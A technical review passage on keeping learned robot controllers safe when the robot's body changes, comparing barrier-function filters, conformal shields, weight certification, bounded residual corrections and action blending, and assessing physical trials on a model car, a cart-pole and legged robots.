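A control barrier function $h(x)$ assigns a number to every state $x$. The number is zero or positive in a set of states that the designer considers safe, and negative outside it. At each step the filter allows only actions that satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0<\eta<1.$$

If $h$ starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. The setting $\eta$ is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use.

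Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at speed $v$ and distance $d$, and its brakes can slow it at a rate $b$. Distance alone is a poor barrier function, because a fast car may be unable to stop long before it is close. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

When the car brakes fully, the distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so $h$ stays constant. The car can therefore always satisfy the condition by braking fully.

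In Han and Feng's driving task, the training car with the worst brakes slows at 8.2 m/s² and needs 24.4 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the filter acts ten times a second, the car uses up 2 metres of margin per step at that speed. With $\eta=0.1$, the filter permits this only while $h$ is at least 20 metres, so it starts to slow the car when the obstacle is 44.4 metres away. With $\eta$ close to 1, it would wait until the car had to brake almost fully.

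The worst test car in that task slows at only 3 m/s² and needs 67 metres to stop. A filter that still assumes 8.2 m/s² would compute a margin of 20 metres when it intervenes, but the true margin is −22 metres. Even with full braking from that point, the car would reach the obstacle at 11.5 m/s. The theorem still holds, but it applies only to a car with the assumed brakes. To be useful on a new body, a filter has to estimate what that body can do.

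### SafeDPA: a barrier function with an estimated environment

Xiao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation*, do this with a method called SafeDPA. They assume that the next state has the form

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,e_t) + g(x_t,e_t)\,a_t,$$

where $e_t$ describes the environment, including friction, payload and outside forces. The effect of the action $a_t$ must be linear, but $f$ and $g$ can be complicated functions of the state. The method works as follows:

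1. In simulation, train an encoder that compresses $e_t$ into a short description $z_t$, together with networks for $f$ and $g$ that use $z_t$ to predict the next state. The training data come from random actions.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a policy that receives $z_t$ as an extra input.
3. Train an adaptation module to estimate $z_t$ from the most recent states and actions, since nobody can supply $e_t$ on the real machine.
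4. Fine-tune the prediction networks and the adaptation module on a little data from the target machine.
5. In use, send every action through a barrier-function filter that relies on these predictions.

Xiao and colleagues first tried training the encoder together with the policy, as an earlier method for legged robots did, but the resulting description lacked the information needed to predict motion. Any filter that shares its description with a policy could plausibly have this problem. Training on reward captures a property only if it changes which action is best, while the filter needs every property that changes where the body goes.

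The fine-tuning data need not include accidents, because the networks only have to learn how the machine moves. The data can come from a person driving the machine by remote control or from movements in an open space. MESA's target data, by contrast, included violations.

The filter uses a linear barrier function, $h(x)=p^\top x+q$, where $p$ and $q$ are fixed. It looks for the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

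$$p^\top f + p^\top g\,a + q \ \ge\ (1-\eta)h(x_t) + \epsilon.$$

Because the condition is linear in $a$, a computer can find this action quickly. A linear $h$, however, can't represent a stopping distance that grows with the square of speed. For the car that slows at 8.2 m/s², $h=d-2.44v$ would be safe up to 20 m/s, but at that speed it would require 49 metres, twice the stopping distance.

### What SafeDPA's theorem requires

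The margin $\epsilon$ makes up for errors in the predictions. The theorem assumes that the errors in $f$, $g$ and $z$ never exceed $\epsilon_f$, $\epsilon_g$ and $\epsilon_z$, whatever the state, action or environment. It also assumes Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the input of the real or learned dynamics causes at most a proportionate change in the output. For a single state variable with $h=x$, the body stays in the safe set if

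$$\epsilon > \epsilon_f + A\epsilon_g + \epsilon_z(L_f+\hat L_f) + A\epsilon_z(L_g+\hat L_g),$$

where $A$ is the size of the largest action and the $L$ terms limit how fast the real and learned functions can change. With $\epsilon_f=0.02$, $\epsilon_g=\epsilon_z=0.01$, $A=2$ and every $L$ equal to 1, the margin has to exceed 0.10.

The printed theorem subtracts $\epsilon$ from the right-hand side of the safety condition, while the filter adds it. The filter must be correct, because if the prediction could be too high by 0.10, the predicted value has to exceed the requirement by at least that much. Subtracting $\epsilon$ would allow a state whose predicted value is already below the requirement. The general formula also multiplies the errors in $f$ and $g$ by the sum of the entries of $p$. For $h=d-2.44v$ that sum is −1.44, so larger errors would shrink the margin. Using the largest absolute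 entry, 2.44, would fix this.

These slips are easy to repair, but the assumption about errors is harder to satisfy. Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating $\epsilon$ from the fine-tuning data, but acknowledge that exact error bounds for a neural network are difficult to obtain. An estimate from gentle driving may be too small for hard braking, or for a body that changes after fine-tuning. The theorem also assumes that some permitted action satisfies the condition. When the car with weak brakes is 44 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, no such action exists, and a larger $\epsilon$ makes the condition harder to meet.

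The best simulated evidence for SafeDPA comes from a pendulum that must stay within 45 degrees of upright in wind. Every method applied the same kind of filter to a policy that chose actions at random, so any difference came from the filter's model. SafeDPA had no violations in any wind direction. Models trained on one wind direction were safe only in some directions. A model trained on many directions but unable to identify the current one was also safe only in some. A filter therefore gains little from varied training data if its model predicts the average of all the conditions it has seen.

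In another task the pendulum had to swing the long way round to avoid a hazard, and SafeDPA succeeded in every run without a violation. On a simulated robot pushed off course by an outside force, its safety rate was 97.5 per cent, the highest of the methods tested. Had the guarantee held, the rate would have been 100 per cent, so in some runs the errors probably exceeded the margin or no safe action was available. In all these simulations the direction of the force varied and the body stayed the same, though Xiao and colleagues also tested a physical model car with unfamiliar loads.

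### Adaptive Shielding: identifying the body from its motion

SafeDPA needs an error bound in advance. Adaptive Shielding, the method of Kwon and colleagues, measures its errors on the new body during use.

It predicts with a function encoder, the sum $\sum_i b_i\,g_i(s,a)$ in which only the coefficients $b_i$ change from body to body. Suppose a car's speed changes each second by $b_1$ times the brake command plus $b_2$ times its speed. At 10 m/s, the full command slows the car by 7 m/s each second and half the command slows it by 4 m/s. These two measurements give $b_1=-6$ and $b_2=-0.1$. In practice, the basis functions $g_i$ are neural networks, and the measurements are many and noisy.

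This form has the advantage that it can predict correctly outside the training range. If $b_1$ lay between −4 and −8 for every pretraining car, the same two functions would still correctly predict the motion of a car with weak brakes, whose $b_1$ might be −2. They would fail on a car whose wheels lock if no combination of them can describe a skid.

Kwon and colleagues trained the basis functions on 1,000 episodes and then kept them fixed. On 200 episodes with physical parameters outside the training range, the predictions were about as accurate as those of networks that received the true parameters. Encoders with 3, 6, 9 or 12 basis functions eventually reached similar accuracy. A transformer that inferred the body's properties from the same amount of motion was less stable.

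### Turning past errors into a safety margin

Conformal prediction is a way of using past errors to bound the next one. Sort $t$ past errors by size and take the $q$-th smallest as the bound $\Gamma$, where

$$q=\lceil (t+1)(1-\delta)\rceil.$$

With 100 errors and $\delta=0.02$, $q$ is 99, so the bound is the second-largest error. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 2 per cent. The method needs no assumptions about the model's quality, but a poor model leads to a wide bound.

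It does assume that the order of the errors carries no information, and a moving robot's errors violate that assumption. Errors measured while driving slowly are a poor guide to those in the first fast turn. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which adjusts the bound as new errors arrive so that the share of misses stays near $\delta$ over time. The misses can still cluster, most likely when the robot does something new.

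At each step the shield does the following:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard that no single step could bring it into danger, let the policy act freely.
2. Otherwise, sample several candidate actions from the policy and predict the next state for each.
3. Score each candidate by its predicted distance beyond the required clearance, minus $2\Gamma$. One $\Gamma$ covers the error in the robot's position and the other the error in the obstacle's.
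4. Choose at random among the highest-scoring candidates with positive scores. If none is positive, take the one with the highest score.

Suppose three candidate actions have predicted margins of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05. With $\Gamma=0.04$, their scores are 0.22, 0.04 and −0.03, and the shield rejects the last. With $\Gamma=0.20$, all three scores are negative, so the shield carries out the first action without any assurance that it is safe.

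During the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield collects errors and does not yet apply the conformal bound, so it offers the least protection while the controller still has little information about the body. This period lasts five seconds at 20 decisions a second. It would be half the episode in the 2020 CartPole task, where episodes last 200 steps.

### What the bound permits

The theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of steps at which the shield can't select an action that it predicts to be safe. In those steps the violation rate could be 100 per cent. In the others it is at most $\delta$, provided the error bound holds as often as it should. Together these give

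$$\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\delta = \delta + \varepsilon(1-\delta).$$

With the paper's setting of $\delta=0.02$ and a hypothetical $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the bound is $0.02+0.05\times0.98=0.069$, which allows 69 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000.

The theorem establishes only that a suitable $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 exists, without giving its value. With $\varepsilon=1$, the bound permits a violation at every step. The bound becomes informative once someone measures how often all candidates fail the check, which Kwon and colleagues do not report.

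Even the best case, $\varepsilon=0$, is weak protection against catastrophes. If each step carried an independent 2 per cent risk and one failure ended the run, the probability of failing within 200 steps would be

$$1-0.98^{200}\approx 0.98.$$

The real risk is probably lower, since a large prediction error does no harm in open space. But to guarantee at most a 5 per cent chance of failure over those 200 steps, the limit per step, $\delta$, would have to be about 0.026 per cent. Ordinary conformal prediction would need about 3,900 past prediction errors to support a $\delta$ that small, and with 100 it cannot go below about 1 per cent.

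A long-run average is also unaffected by any finite number of early failures. A robot that violated the constraint at each of its first 100 steps and never again would have a long-run violation rate of zero, even though in safety-critical adaptation the first violation would have ended the episode.

The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on how many steps ahead the shield predicts, typically one or two. A car travelling at 20 m/s and making 20 decisions a second moves one metre per step, so a two-step shield could allow full speed until the car is about 2 metres from an obstacle. A barrier function that includes the stopping distance would intervene much earlier. Short predictions suit the slow navigation robots in the experiments better than machines that need many steps to stop.

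### Tests on unseen parameters

During training, Adaptive Shielding also adds a term between −1 and 0 to each action's estimated value. The term reflects how much of the policy's expected future cost comes from that action and similar ones, so if they account for about three quarters of the cost, the term is about −0.75. The term is zero for policies that never violate the constraint, so it does not change which of those policies earns the most reward.

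Kwon and colleagues tested the training term and the shield separately and together. They drew all five physical parameters from outside the training range at once, each with an even chance of coming from the interval below it or the one above, so light bodies were as common as heavy ones. In the Circle task, however, they drew damping only from the upper interval because low values made the simulator unstable.

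The combined method was consistently near the best trade-off between reward and violations, even though it, unlike the competing methods, did not receive the true parameters. Each part alone was somewhat less reliable. CPO and Saute, two methods that enforce cost limits in training, also had low violation rates but earned less reward. The results on unseen parameters appear only in graphs.

The published tables make the shield's own contribution look less certain. They compare the combined method with RCPO, the algorithm it builds on, across eight tasks, apparently on bodies from the training range. The combined method had a lower violation rate than RCPO on 6 tasks with 5 candidate actions, 4 with 10, 2 with 20 and 7 with 50. More candidates should help if the predictions are good, so this pattern looks more like noise from only three training runs. Kwon and colleagues attribute it to prediction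 errors and random sampling.

With another base algorithm, PPO-Lag, the training term and the filter together cut the violation rate on one task from 13.4 per cent to between 2.0 and 4.3 per cent. The training term alone, at the same strength, cut it to 2.2 per cent, so most of the improvement here seems to have come from training a safer policy rather than filtering its actions.

Another experiment varied 14 properties of the simulated cheetah, including the lengths of its body segments, and again found a better trade-off than RCPO with the true parameters. This is one of the few tests that change the robot's shape. However, the constraint was a speed limit, so a longer leg affected how the robot moved but not which states were unsafe.

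The shield adds little computing time. The figures below compare whole episodes with RCPO and with the combined method:

| Robot and task | RCPO, seconds | Combined method, seconds | Steps that trigger the full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Goal | 3.94 | 5.05 | 18.1% |
| Car, Button | 4.18 | 5.63 | 27.5% |
| Car, Push | 4.72 | 6.54 | 25.7% |
| Car, Circle | 2.58 | 3.04 | 7.3% |
| Point, Goal | 3.81 | 4.32 | 15.5% |
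| Point, Button | 4.14 | 5.60 | 29.1% |
| Point, Push | 3.48 | 5.03 | 7.5% |
| Point, Circle | 2.49 | 2.61 | 7.3% |

The increase ranges from 5 to 45 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, the largest difference is less than 2 milliseconds per step. The last column shows how often the robot came close enough to danger for the shield to examine candidate actions. It doesn't show how often the policy's own choice would have been unsafe, or how often the shield found no safe action.

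Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence when the encoder's training data cover extreme dynamics poorly. They recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection and reporting its trigger rates and failures.

### SafeAdapt: safety on the old task

A filter leaves the policy free to change. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead restricts the policy's weights so that no update can make the policy unsafe on the task it learned first.

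The method starts from a policy that is safe on the source task and a list of the unsafe actions in each state. It then finds a range for each weight such that the policy's preferred action is always safe while every weight stays within its range. If an update takes a weight outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest limit. For example, if a weight is 0.80 and can change by 0.05 either way, an update to 0.91 becomes 0.85. To certify the ranges, the method calculates the lowest total probability that any network within them could assign to the safe actions. If a state has two safe actions and their total probability exceeds two thirds, at least one of them has more than a third. Every unsafe action has less than a third, so the policy prefers a safe one.

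The proof applies when there are finitely many states and actions, every state has at least one safe action, and the policy always takes its preferred action. Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on small grids. In one test, a policy that had learned to cross a frozen lake was retrained on a lake with holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, 10 per cent of runs on the original lake were safe. A standard method that discourages changes to important weights raised this to 60 per cent, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100 per cent. With all three methods, the policy learned to cross the new lake every time. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt's performance on the new task dropped slightly.

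The certificate does not guarantee safety on the new lake, where the policy may fall through holes while it learns. The policy's input included which lake it was on, so the certificate did not rule out moves on the new lake that had been unsafe on the old one. A controller usually receives no such signal when its body changes. If the same state can occur with either body, the certificate rules out an action that was unsafe with the old body, even if it is now the only safe one. For a robot that carries a heavy load for a day, the guarantee would be useful once the robot returns to its original weight, but it does not protect the robot while it carries the load.

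### Residual adaptation: a limit on the correction

Jayasinghe and colleagues keep the trained policy frozen and add a learned correction $u_t$ to its action:

$$a_t=\pi(s_t)+u_t, \qquad \lVert u_t\rVert\le\varepsilon_u.$$

Each joint also has its own limit. A gate increases the correction's influence when performance drops and reduces any part of it that opposes the frozen policy. For example, if the policy commands 0.4 and the correction is −0.2, a gate that keeps a quarter of opposing corrections makes the final command 0.35 instead of 0.2.

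With 15 per cent more mass, the simulated Go1 regained half of its lost reward in 168 steps with the correction, compared with 1,950 for the frozen policy alone. Without the rule about opposing corrections, it took 3,367 steps, longer than with no correction. In a test with higher friction, the robot did not recover within 4,500 steps when the correction was unrestricted, however many features the correction could use. With all the restrictions, it recovered in 189 steps. These results support the claim that limiting a correction matters more than making it more expressive.

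The proof shows that the gate never makes the correction oppose the frozen policy more strongly and never lets it exceed the size limit. Jayasinghe and colleagues state that this is "not a stability theorem". It matters for safety only if the frozen policy can still stabilise the new body. If that policy now leans the robot too far, the gate weakens the correction that would bring it back. With a severe loss of motor strength, the robot failed with or without the correction.

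### AutoSafe: blending in a safe action

An abrupt filter can also slow learning. Whenever it replaces the policy's action with a fixed fallback, the result no longer depends on what the policy proposed, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, address this with AutoSafe, which blends the learner's action with one from a controller that the designer trusts:

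$$\tilde a=(1-\lambda)a_{\text{learner}}+\lambda a_{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. This moves the average action towards the trusted one and multiplies the variance of the learner's random exploration by $(1-\lambda)^2$, so a quarter of the variance remains at $\lambda=0.5$.

AutoSafe aims to keep the probability of an unsafe action below a chosen limit. Suppose the learner's action has an average safety margin of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the trusted action has a margin of 0.5. To keep the average at least two standard deviations above zero, the smallest sufficient weight is

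$$\lambda=\frac{2(0.1)-0.1}{0.5-0.1+2(0.1)}=\frac16.$$

The blended margin then has an average of 0.167 and a standard deviation of 0.083. If the margins are Gaussian, the chance of an unsafe action is about 2.3 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the margin changes approximately linearly between the two actions. This assumption can fail badly in front of an obstacle. If the learner steers right slightly too late and the trusted controller steers left, a blend of the two steers closer to straight ahead. A new body adds another risk, because the measured margin and the trusted controller may both suit only the old body. Cao and colleagues report smoother learning in simulation, with safety comparable to that of standard filters. They also trained the method on a physical cart-pole.

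### What a new body could break

The five guarantees limit different things:

| Method | What it bounds | Main assumptions | How a new body could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | The state, which stays in a safe set | Known limits on all prediction errors; a safe action exists | Larger errors than assumed, or brakes too weak for any action to work |
| Adaptive Shielding | The long-run share of unsafe steps | The error bound holds at the stated rate; $\varepsilon$ is small | Failure in the first 100 steps, or too few safe candidates |
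| SafeAdapt | Unsafe preferred actions on the source task | Finite states and actions; complete safety labels | The source certificate survives but does not cover the new body |
| Residual adaptation | The size and direction of the correction | The frozen policy still stabilises the body | A limited correction may be too small to prevent a fall |
| AutoSafe | The probability of an unsafe action at a given state | A correct margin, roughly linear between actions; a safe fallback | The fallback may no longer be safe, or the margin may be wrong |

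None of these methods can account for a wider car unless someone updates the definition of safety. SafeDPA's barrier function and the clearance in Adaptive Shielding do not depend on the estimated dynamics, so even with a perfect prediction of the car's path, both would still use the old width. As with CARL's catastrophe predictor, the remedy is to measure the car's new width.

If the brakes may be weak, the filter must leave enough stopping distance before their strength has been measured. If the controller can detect obstacles 40 metres ahead and the brakes may slow the car at only 3 m/s², the car's speed must not exceed $\sqrt{2\times3\times40}\approx15.5$ m/s. At 20 m/s, no filter could stop a car with brakes that weak in time, however quickly it estimated their strength. Once test stops have shown that the car slows at 8.2 m/s², the same formula allows 25.6 m/s.

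## What has been shown on physical robots and vehicles?

A safety guarantee that assumes a limit on prediction errors may not hold if errors on the physical machine exceed that limit. Physical trials are slow and can break equipment, so researchers usually run tens of them where a simulator could run thousands. The number of trials therefore matters as much as the success rate, as do any safeguards that kept failures from damaging the machine.

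### A model car towing a chair

Xiao and colleagues tested SafeDPA, their adaptive policy with a barrier-function filter, on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle in the middle of the floor. A motion-capture system tracked its position, and an on-board computer chose its speed and steering 20 times a second. They changed how the car moved by making it drag a cardboard box, a movable chair or a heavier chair. Training had not included these objects, but it had included this type of disturbance, because the simulator applied random drag forces.

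Before the tests, the car drove in circles on a floor clear of obstacles, with nothing attached, to collect data for fine-tuning. This dataset contained 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving, and was 0.1 per cent of the size of the simulated one.

One of the comparison methods was Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021. RMA first trains a policy that receives a description of its surroundings, then trains a second network to estimate that description from recent motion. The version in this test had a penalty for collisions in training but no safety filter. These are the safety rates:

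| Controller | Box | Chair | Nothing attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 90% | 100% | 75% |
| SafeDPA without fine-tuning | 70% | 45% | 34% |
| RMA with collision penalty | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Fine-tuning helped in every condition. Comparing the model with and without fine-tuning is most informative because both versions used the same filter. Without fine-tuning, the model overestimated how far the car would travel. Fine-tuning made its predictions about ten times as accurate on recordings that included the box and the chair, even though the car towed nothing while collecting the fine-tuning data. Much of the original error therefore probably came from how the simulator modeled the car rather than from the load.

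The unloaded car had the lowest safety rate under both versions of SafeDPA and the joint lowest under RMA. A towed load probably slows the car and gives the controller more time to steer around the obstacle. SafeDPA tolerated unfamiliar loads in this experiment, but the loads may have made the task safer. A change that made the car faster or weakened its brakes would be a harder test.

Xiao and colleagues report a 300 per cent increase in safety over the comparison methods under unseen disturbances. That matches the chair result, where the rate of safe runs rose from 25 to 100 per cent. Averaged over the three conditions in the table, the increase is about 165 per cent, from 33 per cent for RMA to 88 per cent for SafeDPA. The paper does not give any rate for the heavier chair. It also does not give the number of trials, so the 75 per cent rate could mean three safe runs in four or 15 in 20.

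RMA reached the goal in every run, although most of its runs were unsafe. Collisions evidently did not stop the car from completing the task, so they were much less serious than the catastrophes that safety-critical adaptation is meant to prevent. A full-size car would also have to estimate its own position.

Han and Feng varied a car's mass, brakes and tyre grip much more directly, but their deployment tests used simulated cars. These tests replaced one simulated car with another, so they could not measure the effect of errors that all the simulated cars share.

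### Learning on a physical cart-pole

Cao and colleagues trained a controller on a physical cart-pole. Their AutoSafe method blends the learned controller's action with that of a trusted controller, which takes over completely if the system reaches the edge of its safe region. A Raspberry Pi, a small and inexpensive computer, chose an action 50 times a second, while a separate workstation trained the policy and periodically sent the Pi new weights. Over three runs, performance improved and the trusted controller's share of the action fell.

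The cart and pole did not change after training began, so this experiment tested safe learning rather than adaptation to changed physical parameters. Cao and colleagues describe the interaction as safe but do not report the number of violations in the physical runs. In their simulated cart-pole runs, AutoSafe had no violations, while the same learning algorithm without protection averaged 74 per training run. Each simulated training run had 200,000 steps, which would take about 67 minutes on a real machine at the same control rate.

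How early the trusted controller steps in also matters. On a simulated drone, AutoSafe averaged one violation per training run when the switching threshold gave the learner the most freedom. With the threshold halfway between that setting and full control by the trusted controller, it had no violations in five runs and earned a higher reward. Even one violation in a million steps matters on a real drone, because hitting the floor once may damage it beyond repair.

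Cao and colleagues derived the trusted controller and its safe region from a model of the cart-pole they had prepared in advance, so both might be unsuitable for a longer pole. Designing the controller for a range of poles would help, but it would shrink the region in which the learner could act freely.

### Legged robots under load

Legged robots have a longer record of adapting to changed bodies. In 2018, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues used meta-learned dynamics models to adapt a small six-legged robot to a missing leg and to pulling a load. They measured how closely the robot followed its intended path, not how often it failed. RMA later showed that a policy trained entirely in simulation could adapt a four-legged robot to unfamiliar ground and loads.

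Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, give enough detail to count failures. They used the Unitree Go2, a 15.7 kg four-legged robot. One network uses the last 20 time steps of motion (0.4 seconds) to estimate the extra mass on the robot's trunk and the properties of each joint, including its range of movement. A second network, the policy, uses these estimates to control the robot's movements. Both networks were trained in simulation, and their weights stayed fixed on the robot.

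Li and colleagues loaded the trunk with one or two 2.5 kg battery packs. In other trials, they restricted all three joints of the front right leg to 30 or 10 per cent of their normal range. They did this in software, by making the motors resist strongly outside the permitted range. In the comparison runs, the same policy received the description of a normal Go2 throughout. Each controller had ten trials per condition, and a trial failed if the robot fell or any joint moved faster than 15 radians per second. The published scores are relative to the best result, so these figures are converted back:

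| Change to the robot | Successes, no adaptation | Successes, adaptation | Time to failure, no adaptation | Time to failure, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg restricted to 30% of range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 s | 13 s |
| Leg restricted to 10% of range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 s | 4 s |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 s | 12 s |
| 5 kg load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 s | 10 s |

Adaptation reduced failures from 35 in 40 trials to 17, which is strong evidence that it helps, but not that the robot is safe. The adapted robot still failed in five of ten trials with a 5 kg payload and in seven of ten with the tightest restriction, although Li and colleagues say that it "maintains stable locomotion" with a fully locked leg and a 5 kg payload. Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

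The 5 kg load was within the training range, which covered trunk masses from 3 kg below normal to 7 kg above. Slow estimation is unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the estimates settled within 0.4 seconds in simulation, while the robot without adaptation took an average of four seconds to fail under the same load. The policy may have been unable to handle the load even with a good estimate, or the estimates may have been worse on the real robot than in simulation. Giving the policy the true mass on the robot would help separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues did this only in simulation.

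The comparison also exaggerates the benefit over a robust fixed policy, because a policy that relies on an accurate description of its body can do badly when that description is false. A policy trained with domain randomisation and no description might have succeeded more often at 2.5 kg than the three times shown in the table.

In further tests, Li and colleagues added the 5 kg load or restricted the leg while the robot was walking. The robot kept the restricted leg's foot on the ground and used the leg as a crutch. Under the load, it lowered its trunk and kept its feet on the ground longer. Both responses are sensible, but Li and colleagues show only representative trials and give no failure counts.

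Both the weight and the position of a load affect how a robot walks. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy via Decoupling Reaction Force Control* (2025) describes tests that added 2.5 kg at a time to a robot's load until the robot fell within ten seconds, with ten trials per controller at each weight. The paper's method, which adjusts the forces at the feet during use, did best. In a separate test with an off-centre load of 2.5 kg, the robot gradually drifted left without this adjustment and walked straighter with it.

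A 2.5-kilogram load placed 10 centimetres to one side tips the robot with a torque of $2.5\times9.81\times0.1\approx2.5$ newton-metres. Li and colleagues' description of the robot includes the trunk's mass but not the load's position. Even with a perfect estimate of the mass, their policy could not account for this torque in advance and would have to correct the tilt after the sensors detected it.

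### Lost power and missing legs

In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) worked with Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. They point out that a heavy robot can't step as quickly as a light one and has less motor strength to spare, so it can't rely on quick steps to avoid falling. Their policy therefore controls the timing of the robot's steps as well as the position of its joints.

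In training, any joint could lose power at a random moment. The policy receives no fault signal and must infer the fault from its last three observations. Most of the benefit came from adding one earlier observation to the current one, which suggests that a very short stretch of motion is enough to reveal a dead motor. Gravina and colleagues tested 1,024 simulated robots at a time with random faults on stepped ground, and knee faults were generally the hardest.

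The physical Kyon robot kept walking on flat ground after the power to its rear left knee was cut. The paper shows this in a sequence of pictures but does not give the number of trials or failures. The robot had no system for sensing the terrain, so the policy received zeros in place of terrain measurements. The policy handled stairs and slopes in simulation, but these have not been tested on the physical robot.

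These faults were also imposed in software, by scaling down the motor's torque. This is safer because the same software can restore power if the robot starts to fall. It also makes the fault more consistent than a real one, since a torque command of zero produces the same fault every time, whereas a worn gearbox might slip at some angles and jam at others.

*Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) reports tests on a six-legged robot with one or two legs missing, in four combinations. For each combination, the researchers used a search in simulation to find a way of walking, then ran it on the damaged robot. The real robot veered off course more than the simulated one, which they attribute to an unbalanced body, looseness in the legs and errors in the model. They considered the real robot's behaviour acceptable, and it could walk in cases where the damage would otherwise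 have immobilised it.

This approach does not require testing gaits on the robot, but someone has to specify in the simulator which legs are missing. It suits a robot that can stop safely and wait for a new plan, whereas a robot that loses a leg while running needs a response within a fraction of a second.

A robot can also fail without falling. *FT-WBC* (2026) considers legged robots that carry an arm, which adds weight, shifts the balance and relies on the body to extend its reach. After a motor fails, such a robot might still walk but be unable to hold its arm steady enough for its task. If the arm is carrying something dangerous, that could be catastrophic.

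### What simulation leaves out

A real fall can bend a leg or loosen a joint. The controller then has to adapt again, and the data it collected before the fall no longer describe the robot accurately. If all 17 failures with adaptation in the Go2 tests had been falls, and each fall had an independent 10 per cent chance of damaging the robot, the chance of at least one damaging fall would have been about 83 per cent ($1-0.9^{17}$).

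The damage from a fall also grows with size. If two robots have the same shape and density and fall from heights proportional to their size, the energy of the fall is proportional to mass to the power of 4/3. Kyon is 4.3 times as heavy as the Go2, so its fall would release about seven times as much energy, or 1.6 times as much per kilogram. A larger robot topples slightly more slowly, which gives the controller more time, but it also needs longer to move a leg into place.

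Delay is another difference, because a command takes time to travel from the computer to the motor and the body keeps moving in the meantime. Once a uniform pole 0.6 metres long begins to fall, its lean grows by about 10 per cent in 20 milliseconds and by about 64 per cent in 100 milliseconds. Gravina and colleagues checked for this problem before they used the real robot by connecting a second simulator to the robot's own communication software, which runs separately from the policy and adds timing differences that were absent from training.

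Parts also wear. For example, the play in the six-legged robot's joints can get worse during an experiment. Wear makes it harder to compare two controllers on the same robot, because the controller tested second runs on more worn parts. Alternating the controllers from trial to trial would spread the wear evenly between them.

Physical trials also require resetting the machine after a failure. The Go2 tests with fixed changes took 80 trials, and a person presumably had to set the robot back on its feet after each fall. By comparison, the network that estimates the body was trained on 147 million simulated steps, equivalent to 34 days of continuous walking at 50 steps a second. When Nagabandi, Konolige and colleagues trained a physical hand to rotate Baoding balls in 2019, they automated the reset. A ramp collected the dropped balls, and a robot arm put them back in the hand. This works because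 dropping a ball does little harm. Resetting a fallen robot automatically would require either a machine that can lift it or a robot that can stand up by itself, and Gravina and colleagues name fall recovery as future work.

A harness can catch a legged robot before it hits the ground, but it can also distort the results. A rope pulling upward with 49 newtons supports the full weight of a 5 kg load, so a robot that seems to have adapted to the load may not be carrying it. The rope therefore has to stay slack until the robot falls, and the researchers have to count each catch as a failure. Neither Li and colleagues nor Gravina and colleagues describe a harness.

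### Estimating the body or retraining the controller

RMA and the methods tested on the Go2 and Kyon adapt without changing any weights, so they respond within a fraction of a second and don't risk ruining skills the policy already has. Engineers can also test the policy beforehand with every estimate it might receive, including wrong ones.

Wrong estimates are the main danger. In the comparison runs with the Go2, the policy controlled the robot as if it were normal when it was carrying 5 kg, and it failed all ten times. An estimator with the same error would do no better. The policy also cannot respond to a change missing from its description of the robot, such as an off-centre load, except through the change's effect on the ordinary sensor readings. Even a perfect estimate won't help if no behaviour the policy learned in simulation works on the changed robot.

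Learning on the machine can find new behaviour, but each update produces an untested controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning without a dynamics model as needing a lot of data and having no built-in guarantee of stability or safety. Any protection has to come from something else, such as AutoSafe's trusted controller, which must suit the changed machine.

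SafeDPA's fine-tuning is a compromise that avoids much of this risk, because the weights change only after the car has driven on an open floor and stay fixed once it has to avoid an obstacle. Schoellig and colleagues also review Bayesian optimisation, which can tune a few settings of an existing controller in a small number of trials on the machine. With so few settings, engineers can more easily limit what the controller might do, but the controller can't learn an entirely new way to walk.

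Whether it is better to estimate a physical change or learn on the robot also depends on how long the change will last. Suppose a robot with a new load falls in 50 per cent of its walks when it only estimates the load. If learning on the robot would cause 20 extra falls and then reduce the rate to 25 per cent, it would prevent more falls than it caused only after 80 further walks. Estimation is probably safer for a load that the robot carries for an afternoon. For a permanent change, such as a new arm, learning might be worth the extra falls if the robot can practise where a fall does little damage.
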